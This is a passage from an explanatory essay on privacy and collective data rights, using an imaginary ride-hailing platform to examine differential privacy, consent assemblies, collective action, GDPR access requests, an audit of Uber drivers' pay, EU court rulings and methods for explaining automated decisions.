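$$\Pr[K(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[K(D') \in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection and less accurate answers. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the multiplier $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105. If an output has a 10 per cent chance of appearing when a woman's record is left out of the data, it can have at most about an 11 per cent chance when her record is included.

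Dwork and Roth give an example of a harm that this leaves out. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer that knows a man smokes raises his premium. The study would have reached the same conclusion without him, so his premium would have risen anyway. In their view the study has not leaked his information, because the increase resulted from the conclusion rather than from his participation. He may even benefit, if the finding persuades him to stop smoking.

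Acemoglu and colleagues would count this as a loss of privacy for the smoker, since the insurer now knows more about him. Dwork and Roth's definition is more practical for medical research, because a standard that protected smokers from the finding would also prevent researchers from reporting it. Both sides agree that the smoker could not have kept his premium down by refusing to join the study, which is what matters for consent.

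The imaginary platform's analysts could follow this standard when they count the 600 day drivers with children at home. The most common method, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, adds random noise that averages about 10 drivers in size. The analysts might see 590 or 610, which is 74 or 76 per cent of the day shift, and they would draw the same conclusion about pay as before. The platform would still cut the pay of all 800 day drivers, even though it had kept each driver's family life confidential.

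### Erasing one person from a model

In some circumstances, people in Europe can also demand that an organisation erase their data. Deleting a record from a database does not change a model that the organisation has already trained on that record. To remove the record's influence, the organisation has to retrain the model without it or use "machine unlearning", a set of techniques that aim for the same result with less computation.

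Retraining from scratch is the best result the person can hope for, because it produces the model the company would have had if she had never taken part. This is the comparison between $D$ and $D'$ in the definition of differential privacy. A company that trained with strong differential privacy has already ensured that the two models would be almost the same. Without that protection, the difference is still usually small if many other records support the same pattern. If one driver with children has her record erased, the share of day drivers with children falls from 75 per cent to 74.97 per cent (599 out of 799). The platform still knows that she works by day, so it can apply the pattern to her as before.

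Erasure helps people with unusual records more than it helps others. A model may have memorised a strange sentence that only one person wrote, and retraining it without her messages would remove that sentence. Dwork and Roth point out that people who stand out may be those for whom privacy matters most. But population-level harm depends on what the model learned from patterns that many records share, and erasing one person's records changes those parts of the model least.

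### Refusing together

The two people in the economic example would both be better off if they agreed not to sell, and the agreement would hold. Neither would sell alone for £7.20, because they would lose privacy worth £20 to them. To tempt one of them, the platform would have to pay £20 for information worth £16.40. If they each valued their privacy at only £15, however, the platform could pay one of them slightly more than £15 and still make a profit. The other would lose £9.60 of privacy and receive nothing. An agreement among thousands of people has the same weakness, since some will care much less about their privacy than others.

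One response is to let a representative group decide for everybody. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies" as an alternative to website notices that ask each visitor for consent. An assembly's members would be randomly selected to match the affected population in characteristics such as gender, income and education. They would hear from interested parties, discuss the proposed use of data, and decide whether to consent and on what conditions. Consent assemblies are modelled on citizens' assemblies, which Ireland has used to consider same-sex marriage and abortion.

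Kyi and colleagues argue that nobody can give informed consent to every notice they see, and that the harm often affects whole communities. Sometimes a company has no practical way to ask each person, for example when it wants to train a model on data it collected years ago. Other reforms still leave the decision to individuals. Global Privacy Control, a browser setting for refusing tracking on every site at once, is not built into Chrome or Safari, and users cannot use it to specify which kinds of data they would be happy to share. Software that predicts what each user would agree to needs a great deal of personal data.

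An assembly of 50 drivers on the imaginary platform would have about 40 day drivers and 10 night drivers. It could let the platform use trip records to set pay on condition that the platform published average pay for each shift every month. Those averages would be enough to detect whether pay had moved from day drivers to night drivers. If the assembly could withdraw its consent, it might also be able to contest the new formula.

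Under the GDPR, consent has to come from the person whose data it is, so an assembly could not consent for others unless the law changed. The 10 night drivers could lose every vote. Fifty strangers could agree on behalf of a driver who would have refused, which is hard to call consent in the usual sense, and it might be more accurate to call the assembly a regulator chosen by lot. The evidence for the proposal is also thin. Kyi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people negotiating over privacy settings reached agreement in 97.5 per cent of scenarios, in just over three minutes. Drivers whose pay rises only when other drivers' pay falls would probably need longer. The assemblies are so far only a design, and their inventors leave trials to future research.

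People can also act together without asking for permission by changing the data they supply, which researchers call algorithmic collective action. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of job applicants who all put the same formatting tag in their CVs so that an automated system will learn to associate the tag with a skill that employers want. The "critical mass" is the smallest share of people needed to achieve a chosen level of success.

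There is no universal figure for it. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, give a formula for the least success a group can expect. For a single group that controls both the CVs and the skill labels attached to them, and a system that learns perfectly from its data, the formula reduces to

$$S(\alpha) \ge 1 - \xi\,\Delta\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

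Here $\alpha$ is the group's share of the data, and $S$ is how often the system gives the group's chosen label to a CV with the tag. The share of ordinary CVs that already have the tag is $\xi$, and $\Delta$, which is at most 1, measures how strongly ordinary data favours a different label. In the hardest case, $\Delta$ is 1. Then, if one ordinary CV in 1,000 already has the tag, a group that makes up 1 per cent of applicants is guaranteed to succeed about 90 per cent of the time. If one in 100 has it, the group needs to make up about 9 per cent of applicants for the same guarantee.

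Those shares are far smaller than the three-quarters of respondents who would have to withdraw to double the margin of error in the platform's survey. A few people can plant a rare signal because little other data contradicts it, but when people only withhold their data, the same pattern remains in everyone else's. Refusal is more effective when it comes from the people whose data reveals the sensitive fact. If no pregnant customers had joined Target's registry, the analysts would have had no examples to learn from. Mass refusal can also create political pressure, as it did when patients in England opted out of sharing their GP records.

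Drivers would find it hard to plant a signal, because the platform records their trips itself. But they can choose which jobs to accept, as DoorDash couriers did in the #DeclineNow campaign when they agreed to turn down badly paid orders. Groups can also hinder each other. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), by Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, finds that success depends on both the sizes of the groups and how well their aims match. Day drivers and night drivers who each tried to teach the system to favour their own shift might achieve very little. So far the evidence comes from theory and from simulations in which the company does not try to counter the groups.

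When a company uses differential privacy to protect individual users, it also makes it harder for them to influence its model as a group. Solanki and colleagues studied a common differentially private training method that caps the influence of each record and adds noise. In simulations on several datasets, the method reduced a group's power to change what the model learned, so the group had to be larger to get the same result.

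### What refusal still protects

Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent, but they object to relying on it alone to protect privacy. Plenty of information has little connection with anyone else's data, such as what a patient told her doctor last week. For this information, the correlation in the formula from the economic example is close to zero, and nearly all the uncertainty remains until she chooses to share it. Even where inference works, it gives the company only a probability, and a pregnancy score is less damaging than a copy of the test result.

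Refusing to take part also protects people from being identified as participants. Dwork and Roth describe genetic studies that published only how common certain gene variants were among patients with a disease. Someone who had a person's DNA could in theory use those figures to work out whether that person was one of the patients. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, closed public access to such figures. People who had declined to join a study did not face this risk, but its conclusions about people with similar genes could still harm them.

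A person may also refuse to share data on moral grounds, whatever effect the refusal has. A conscientious objector doesn't have to show that the army will be weaker without him. Similarly, a driver may refuse to help build a system she thinks is unfair, even if it will be just as accurate without her data. Some refusals mainly benefit other people. Someone who declines to upload her contact list gives up a small convenience and keeps her friends' details out of a network they may have chosen not to join.

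In medical research, consent is one protection among several. Before researchers ask a patient for consent, they have to persuade an ethics board that the study's likely benefits justify its risks, and the patient can still refuse. Barocas and Nissenbaum observe that online, by contrast, almost any use of data becomes permissible once a person has agreed to it.

Refusal can also hide evidence that the day drivers need. Suppose a researcher asks all 1,000 drivers for their pay records, and the night drivers, who earn more under the new formula, decline. She can find the fall in day pay but not the matching rise at night, because the drivers whose records would show it have good reason to keep them private.

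## Access to data, alone and pooled

A driver can get her own pay records without a researcher's help by making an access request. Brahim Ben Ali, from the outskirts of Lille, tried this after he began driving for Uber in 2015. He sometimes worked 60 to 70 hours a week for less than €6 an hour and couldn't understand why other drivers were making more. He recalls in Swissinfo's *Uber drivers' fight against algorithms runs through Switzerland* that Uber either refused his requests or met them only in part.

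Ben Ali wanted to compare himself with other drivers, but even a complete reply would not have let him do so, because the records of their earnings were in their files, which only they could request.

### What Uber sends back

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, describe what British drivers receive when they request their data from Uber. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps platform workers obtain data about their work. Each driver signs a statement authorising the organisation to request and receive the data on the driver's behalf. Uber typically sends 40 to 45 files, about 35 of which are tables from different parts of its internal systems, with trips in one table and payments in another. Uber also provides a guide to the contents, but the researchers still had to check their interpretation against weekly earnings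 reports and with drivers.

The drivers particularly wanted to know the take rate, the share of the passenger's fare that Uber keeps. Calculating it for a trip requires both the fare and what the driver was paid. Uber had removed fares from the weekly reports when it introduced dynamic pricing, and it later banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. The access files included fares but had no trip number linking them to payments, so the researchers had to match the two by the times recorded.

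One year of fares was missing. Until February 2022, a field called "original fare" held the price the passenger had paid. For the next twelve months it apparently held something else, and the commission charges disappeared from the payments table. Uber was changing its payment arrangements at the time, after the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that its drivers were workers, not independent contractors. In February 2023 the field seems to have returned to its earlier meaning. A driver who opened his own file would have been unlikely to notice these changes.

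An access request is also limited to data about the person asking. It would not reveal the objective of a pay system, such as completing more trips or widening the company's margin, because that is not a fact about any one driver. A day driver's file on the imaginary platform would not show what she would have earned under the old formula.

### Looking for £5 a week

Suppose her weekly pay varies around its average with a standard deviation of £60. She compares her average pay in the year before the new formula with her average in the year after. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone is likely to push that comparison off, is

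$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{k\,w}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $w$ is the number of weeks on each side of the change, and $k$ is the number of drivers whose records are in the comparison. With one driver and 52 weeks, it comes to about £12. The formula has cost her £5 a week, less than half of that. About one time in three, her records would show that her pay had gone up.

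If 100 day drivers pool their files, the error shrinks by a factor of ten, to about £1.20. Their average loss of £5 is then more than four times the error, and chance alone would very rarely produce a loss that large.

Statisticians often plan a study so that it has an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. By that standard, 44 day drivers with a year of records on each side would be enough, while a single driver would need 44 years of records on each side.

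| Whose records | True average change per week | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One day driver | −£5 | £11.77 |
| 100 day drivers | −£5 | £1.18 |
| 100 night drivers | +£20 | £1.18 |
| All 1,000 drivers | £0 | £0.37 |

Collecting every driver's file would not help unless someone sorted the files by shift, because the gains and losses cancel out overall. With the files sorted, a random sample of 100 drivers would be enough to show the difference. About 80 would work by day and 20 by night, and the £25 gap between the two groups' changes would be more than eight times its standard error.

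Comparing the shifts also guards against an error that more files cannot correct. The standard error assumes that chance changes in one driver's earnings are unrelated to those in another's. If demand fell across the city and every driver lost £5 a week, the files of 100 day drivers would show the same loss as under the new formula. But night drivers would also have lost £5, so the comparison would show no gap between the shifts. The comparison would still fail if something else had affected only the day shift, such as a new bus service that stopped running at eight.

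A researcher who doesn't suspect that the shift matters can sort the drivers in other ways, such as by age or neighbourhood. But if she tries 20 splits that have nothing to do with pay, she should expect about one to look significant by chance. The usual correction is to require a larger difference, in this case about three standard errors instead of two. The loss among 100 day drivers would still meet that threshold. However, she can only sort drivers by what she can learn from the files. She could use trip times to identify who works by day, but she couldn't tell from pay records who has children at home.

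Outcomes that are simply yes or no require many more people, because each person supplies so little information. Suppose a hiring system selects 30 per cent of applicants from one group and 24 per cent from another. That is right at the four-fifths ratio that US employment regulators have traditionally used as a rough test for discrimination. The number of people needed in each group, by the same planning standard, is

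$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[\,0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.24 \times 0.76\,\right]}{(0.30 - 0.24)^2} \approx 860$$

With only 100 applicants in each group, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, twice the size of the gap. An applicant who requested her own file would see only her own rejection, which isn't enough to compare the groups.

Few people make such requests. *The Gap Between Data Rights Ideals and Reality* (Potter, Corren and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 201 studies and other sources and found that people often like the idea of data rights but rarely use them. In one survey, 7 per cent had used the right to data portability, which lets people take away some of their data in a form a computer can read. In another, before the GDPR took effect, about 40 per cent said they would definitely use its right to deletion, but one or two years later about 15 per cent had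 done so.

If 7 per cent of the imaginary platform's drivers obtained their files, 56 would be from the day shift and 14 from the night shift. Those 70 files would be enough to detect the change if the drivers were typical and all gave their files to the same person. Potter and colleagues report that people use their rights more when the data is valuable to them, as with genetic information, so people may be more willing to act when their pay is at stake. Some also prefer to have somebody else do the work, a service that Worker Info Exchange provides.

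### An audit of 1.5 million trips

Binns and colleagues carried out the largest test of this approach, on Uber. When Uber started in Britain, it set fares by time and distance and kept a fixed 20 per cent, which it later raised to 25. In February 2023 it announced dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer the system covered the whole country. Uber now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the location, the time, the chance that someone will cancel, and factors it has not disclosed. The share of the fare it keeps can therefore differ on every trip.

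The audit used files volunteered by 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers spent two years working with Worker Info Exchange and its members, and held a workshop where 15 drivers helped decide what to measure. Partly as a result, the audit calculated hourly pay in two ways. Uber counts working time from when a driver accepts a job until the passenger gets out. An employment tribunal, whose view the Supreme Court upheld, also counted the time a driver spends logged in and waiting. Drivers at the workshop called the chart line based on the tribunal's definition "the real line".

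| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, without waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Driver's share of the fare, mean | 75% | 75% |
| Driver's share of the fare, median | 75% | 71% |
| Uber's surplus per hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation. They don't deduct what drivers spend on fuel, insurance and repairs.

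Hourly pay fell by 14 per cent if waiting counts as work, but by only 3 per cent if it doesn't. On these averages, drivers spent about 60 per cent of their logged-in time on a job before the change and 53 per cent afterwards, so most of the fall came from more waiting. In most months since 2023, the drivers in the audit spent longer waiting for the next job than carrying passengers. Dynamic pricing could have caused this, but so could recruitment. Drivers at the workshop complained of 10,000 new drivers on the road, and extra drivers cost Uber very little because it does not pay for waiting time.

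The figures on shares of the fare show how an accurate average can mislead. Uber had told the BBC that its take rate had been stable for years, and the mean supports that. But a driver with two trips could get £9 of a £10 fare (90 per cent) and £24 of a £40 fare (60 per cent). Her mean share would be 75 per cent, as before, but she would have received £33 of the £50 that passengers paid, compared with £37.50 at a fixed 75 per cent.

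Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Uber took a larger percentage of expensive fares, and on some trips it kept more than half. On others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid, which helped raise the drivers' mean share. Only 46 per cent of drivers received an average share of 75 per cent or more. Around the end of 2024, Uber began to show each driver a weekly average take rate, but drivers still can't see the rate for each trip, so they can't check whether Uber takes a larger share of expensive fares.

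The surplus is the hourly amount Uber has left from a driver's trips after paying the driver but before covering its other costs. It rose by 38 per cent between two longer periods, January 2020 to February 2022 and March 2023 to October 2024. The researchers say the pay figures are adjusted for inflation, but they don't say this about the surplus figures. British prices rose steeply between the two periods, so the real increase may be much smaller.

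To see how dynamic pricing had affected individual drivers, Binns and colleagues picked out the 114 with records for every month from a year before it began to a year after. Hourly pay, counting waiting time, fell for 93 of them and rose for 21. The average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, but the table shows a £3.14 fall for all drivers. The two are inconsistent unless the smaller group's figures are not adjusted for inflation.

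They then looked for how the 21 differed from the other drivers. Hours and years of experience made no clear difference. Drivers whose pay held up tended to accept more of the trips Uber offered, and their share of the fare was more often close to 76 per cent, but both differences were small. They may also have accepted more trips because they got better offers. The two groups had similar pay before the change and diverged after it, though some divergence is inevitable when researchers sort people by whether their pay went up or down.

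So the audit is good evidence that most of these 114 drivers were worse off, but much weaker evidence of which kinds of driver lost. The losses may not follow a simple pattern. Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was focused on targeting different trips to different drivers according to their preferences and behaviour. If the system sorts drivers by traits that are missing from their files, grouping them by shift or age will not reveal who lost.

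The audit's claim that pay became unpredictable is also less secure. The researchers trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 facts about it, such as distance and time of day, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, far worse than guessing the average. The researchers conclude that what drivers had learned over the years about which trips pay well may no longer help them. But a model trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024, almost as well as one trained on 2023. If dynamic pricing had made drivers' old knowledge useless, the 2019 model should have failed too. The 2022 model's failure may come partly from its training data, because Uber changed what its payment fields meant that year.

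### Volunteers and causes

The audit covers 258 of Uber's roughly 100,000 drivers in Britain, or about one in 400. With years of records for these drivers, the sample is large enough to estimate average pay. The bigger problem is that the drivers volunteered. The audit used replies that Uber sent between October 2023 and December 2024, after dynamic pricing had begun, and a driver whose pay had just dropped had more reason to take part than one who was doing well. Adding a thousand similar volunteers would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this bias.

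The researchers compared their sample with other sources. It was 96 per cent men, much like the trade as a whole, and about 58 per cent were under 40, against 52 per cent in a 2019 study based on Uber's own records. These similarities are somewhat reassuring, but they are weak evidence that the volunteers' pay was typical. The sample may also be skewed in the other direction, because drivers who did so badly that they gave up within the year could not be among the 114.

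Binns and colleagues state that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing too. The imaginary researcher could compare day drivers with night drivers, but dynamic pricing reached every Uber driver in Britain within months. London had it first, so a comparison with cities that were still waiting might have helped, but Uber has not published the dates for each region, and most of the drivers in the audit worked in London. However, the variation in how fares are split must come from dynamic pricing, because the split was fixed under the old system.

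The audit depended on years of work by Worker Info Exchange. Getting Uber and other platforms to answer often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. The files record where people drove for most of a decade, so the first processing took place in the organisation's office, on a single laptop that only a senior member of staff could use. The university researchers received a version without names or email addresses and with scrambled driver numbers. Any larger pool would need someone to look after it on the drivers' behalf, which is the idea behind data trusts.

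### Screenshots, credit reports and complaints

Ben Ali found similar help in Switzerland. After Uber disconnected him in 2019, he went to the French data protection authority and then met Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician who had founded the Geneva association PersonalData.IO. According to Swissinfo, the association helps drivers and couriers exercise their data rights, and it joined forces with Ben Ali's union to work out how Uber's system operated. The union could reach drivers whose files the association knew how to use.

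In Germany, a campaign called OpenSCHUFA used the same approach on credit scores. It asked people to request their reports from Schufa, the country's dominant credit scoring company, and donate copies so that analysts could look for bias. Credit reports are harder to interpret than pay records. To judge whether low scores in one district are unfair, an analyst needs to know how many of the people with those scores later failed to repay, which donated reports from a single date won't show. The donated reports may also be skewed, because people with surprisingly bad scores have the most reason to donate.

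American workers have mostly lacked a general right of access to their data. The Shipt Calculator, which Dana Calacci and Alex Pentland developed with worker groups, let delivery workers for the shopping platform Shipt share screenshots of their pay and see the combined results. These showed that a new pay algorithm had affected workers unevenly, as the Uber audit later found in Britain. Collecting data this way is quick and doesn't require the company's cooperation, but a screenshot contains only what the company chose to display. British drivers could not have calculated Uber's take rate from screenshots, because their screens didn't show the passenger's fare.

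Another American project, FairFare, gathers drivers' data to estimate how much ride-hailing platforms keep. It influenced a Colorado law, Senate Bill 24-75, which requires platforms to disclose a trip's fare, distance and direction before a driver accepts it. Although nobody used the pooled data to win a case, it helped drivers by persuading legislators to make the companies disclose information that drivers had been trying to reconstruct.

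All these projects need detailed records. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), Jessica Dai, Paula Gradu and colleagues propose a test that needs only complaints. People report when they believe a system has harmed them, and an analyst checks whether any group sends in more than its share of the reports. The analyst can repeat the check each time a report arrives, and the method corrects for the number of groups examined. The researchers tried it on data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects. It identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that had first revealed the pattern.

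The idea works surprisingly well on the imaginary platform. Suppose every driver whose average pay falls from one year to the next sends in a report. Pay varies so much that chance would affect who reports, but about 532 day drivers and 9 night drivers would still see a fall. Day drivers make up 80 per cent of the workforce and would send about 98 per cent of the reports. About 49 of the first 50 reports would come from the day shift, even though none of those 49 drivers could prove from her own records that the formula had lowered her pay. If the formula had treated both shifts alike, the chance of 49 or more day-shift reports would be roughly one in 5,000.

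The test's weakness is that people don't complain at equal rates. A union active only on the day shift would also produce many reports from day drivers. Day drivers would have to be about 15 times as likely to report as night drivers to create a pattern this strong without any real harm. That seems unlikely here, but a subtler harm would be much easier to confuse with a difference in willingness to complain. The analyst also has to know that 80 per cent of drivers work by day, and possibly only the platform has that figure. Even then, she would learn from the test which group to investigate, but not how much money its members had lost.

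### Requests made for another purpose

Because drivers who request their data for an audit or to prepare a lawsuit are not mainly concerned about privacy, a company might argue that they are misusing the right of access. Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets the company refuse a request or charge a fee if it can prove that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive".

In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU considered whether the purpose of a data request matters, in a case about a German patient who wanted his dental records because he suspected mistakes in his treatment. The BDA's *Position paper on the proposed amendments to the GDPR* (2026) summarises the case law as saying that a company may not refuse a request merely because its purpose is unrelated to data protection, and that the person does not have to give a reason. The BDA, which represents German employers, complains that German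 companies could previously refuse such requests and that the new position makes them harder to handle.

Workers have used this freedom to gather evidence for court. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes the first case in which an Italian court recognised a platform worker as an employee. The worker had used an access request to get information that later served as evidence. Access requests matter most in countries where claimants must prove their case but have no general procedure for making the other side hand over documents.

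In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the Court of Justice of the EU set a limit on the right of access. A man in Austria had signed up for a German optician's newsletter. Thirteen days later he asked for a copy of his data, and when the optician refused, he demanded at least €1,000 in compensation. The optician argued that he made a habit of this, citing articles and lawyers' newsletters about his dealings with other companies. The court ruled that even a person's first request can be excessive if the company shows that the person made it with an abusive intention, such as manufacturing a claim for compensation, and not to learn how the company was using their data or check that the use was lawful.

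The Court of Justice of the EU's press summary, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), lists some of the circumstances that count, including whether the person had to provide the data, why he provided it, and how soon afterwards he made the request. All of these would favour a driver, who has to give a platform her data to work and may have been driving for years before she asks for it. Checking how the platform calculated her pay is also close to what the court regards as the proper purpose of access.

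A court can hold it against someone that he sent requests to many companies and followed them with claims. An organised audit has the opposite pattern, with hundreds of people each asking the same company about themselves, so treating it as a larger version of the optician's problem would be hard to justify. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen expects companies to struggle to meet the threshold in any case. The ruling also confirmed that a person can claim compensation when a company infringes her right of access, if she proves that she suffered actual damage and did not mainly cause it herself.

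Neither ruling binds British courts, because both came after Britain had left the EU, though judges there may take them into account.

### The proposal to change the rule

The Digital Omnibus amendment would let a company refuse an access request when someone abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data", according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The company would still have to prove the abuse, but only to a "reasonable level". Because the text keeps the word "abuse", having another purpose might not be enough to justify a refusal, according to the same analysis. The amendment's practical effect is therefore uncertain.

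Turki reports on a study by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute. They took four workplace cases that had ended in regulatory enforcement or a successful claim, including ones against Uber and the Indian ride-hailing company Ola, and asked how each would have gone under the amended law. They concluded that workers might have to fight a refusal or pay for legal help to obtain information the company already held. This is an informed legal judgement from an institute with a clear interest in the outcome, and nobody can know how courts would read the new wording. But the Commission published the proposal without a full impact assessment.

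A test of motive would also be awkward to apply. A contribution to the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog (2025) points out that a company cannot know what someone intends, and that people could just write that they are concerned about data protection. Writing this might protect a driver who acts alone, but it would work less well for an organised audit, because the statement drivers sign for Worker Info Exchange gives the purposes as worker advocacy and research. A platform in an EU country could present a document like that as proof of a purpose other than data protection.

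The present rules still apply. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, records that the heads of government wanted every omnibus package agreed before the end of 2026. That deadline now looks very ambitious. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported on 6 October that the camps in the European Parliament still disagreed widely. Parliament was still discussing the proposal in mid-November. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung wants legislators to drop the change to access requests, while the BDA wants the accompanying text to state more clearly when a request is excessive.

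That accompanying text could affect audits as much as the rule on purposes. In the Commission's draft, people would have to specify what information they want, and Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* warns that employers could object to requests supported by trade unions as "overly broad and undifferentiated". A specific request could also miss important data. The British researchers learned which fields mattered only by going through all 40-odd files with the drivers. A driver who had asked only for a record of her payments could have received an accurate and complete reply that included no passenger fares.

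## Explanations of single decisions

The files that drivers receive show what a platform paid them but rarely why. European law now gives people a clearer right to an explanation than it did when the GDPR took effect in 2018. But that right covers a single decision about one person, while the day drivers are complaining about a change to 1,000 people's pay.

### A refused phone contract

In the leading case, a phone operator refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a bad risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. It also sent her a score that, according to the court in Vienna, suggested her credit was very good.

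In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) had to decide what further information a woman could demand about a credit agency's assessment of her after a phone operator turned her down. It did not matter that the operator, rather than the agency, had refused her, because an earlier ruling about Schufa had treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself when another company "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

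The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company cannot satisfy this right by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because most people would understand neither. The explanation must let the person tell which of her data the system used. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

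The Viennese court's expert had wanted CK to get more, including the formula and the value it gave to each fact about her. The expert also thought Dun & Bradstreet should list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. Only that list would have let her compare herself with other people.

The CJEU did not require such a list. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule that requests fail when they would reveal trade secrets. The authority or court may therefore be able to make the comparison even when CK can't, but only if somebody first establishes that her explanation requires it.

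A day driver would first have to show that the ruling applies. It covers only fully automated decisions with significant effects, and a platform could argue that £5 a week is not significant. Uber's drivers had to litigate the scope of these rules in Amsterdam. The ruling also came too late to bind British courts.

### The right in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds another right, which covers some decisions people make with the help of an AI system. Under *Article 86* (on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk), a person can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The system must be "high-risk", a category that includes many systems for assessing credit or deciding people's terms of work. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their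 health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, most of the AI Act, including Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. But legislators postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and for the systems that Article 86 covers, those rules start on 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

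While the postponement was still a proposal, the Commission told member states in *Omnibus VII* (2025), a presentation circulated by the Council of the EU, that Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect until some systems counted as high-risk. The final law has the same structure, so the right will probably be of no use before December 2027. Even then, the imaginary platform might argue that a simple pay formula is not an AI system.

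### How an explanation is made

Neither law prescribes a method. One common type of explanation gives each factor a weight, which is easy when a score is a plain sum. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income to twice her savings, both in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 50. A woman with an income of £30,000 and savings of £9,000 scores 48. The average applicant has an income of £28,000 and savings of £6,000, and scores 40. Compared with that average, the woman's income added 2 points and her savings added 6. Both weights are correct and in her favour, but the lender still refuses her because her score is below 50.

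In more complex models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. For example, a high income alone might add 10 points, high savings alone 4, and the two together 20. A common way to divide the 20 points between them is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of teamwork. It adds the factors in every possible order and averages the points each one adds. Income adds 10 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its weight is 13. Savings add 4 or 10, so their weight is 7, and the two weights sum to 20. With dozens of factors there are too many orders to try, so software usually estimates the average.

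The other common type is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have led to a different decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed finding it by searching for the altered data $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the person's real data, $f(x')$ is the system's result for the altered data, and $y'$ is the result she wanted. The distance $d$ measures how much the altered data differs from the real data. The program raises $\lambda$, which sets the penalty for missing $y'$, until the result is close enough to $y'$.

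The woman who scored 48 would have been approved with £1,000 more in savings or £2,000 more in income. Which change is smaller depends on how the lender defines distance. Wachter and her colleagues measured each change against how much that factor usually varies between people, but other definitions are just as legitimate. The lender therefore has some choice over which true explanation to give her.

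### A thousand true explanations

Suppose drivers on the imaginary platform make 50 trips a week, and an average trip paid £10 under the old formula. The new formula calculates the same amount from distance and time, then multiplies it by 0.99 during the day and 1.04 at night. A day driver's weekly pay falls from £500 to £495, and a night driver's rises to £520.

A day driver asks why an average trip paid her £9.90. The platform could truthfully give her any of these answers.

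| Type of explanation | Answer to the day driver |
|---|---|
| Weights, compared with the average daytime trip | The distance and time were average, and the hour made no difference |
| Weights, compared with the average of all trips | The hour lowered your pay by 10p |
| Counterfactual about the number of trips | One more trip would have earned you about £10 more this week |
| Counterfactual about working hours | The same trips at night would have earned you £25 more this week |

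Whether the hour of day appears among the reasons depends only on the choice of average. Even the two answers that mention it wouldn't show her that day pay had fallen or that the money had gone to the night shift. Night work pays more in many jobs, so she would have little reason to be suspicious.

The reason is in the mathematics. A counterfactual keeps the formula the same and changes the person's data, so it compares $f_{\text{new}}(x)$ with $f_{\text{new}}(x')$. To find the harm, someone has to keep the drivers the same and change the formula, then average the difference over a group $G$:

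$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i \in G}\bigl[f_{\text{new}}(x_i) - f_{\text{old}}(x_i)\bigr]$$

This average is negative for the day drivers and positive for the night drivers. The CJEU requires a company to explain the procedure it actually applied, and the platform no longer applies the old formula. The platform could therefore send all 1,000 drivers an accurate explanation without mentioning that it used to calculate their pay differently.

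### Advice that too many people take

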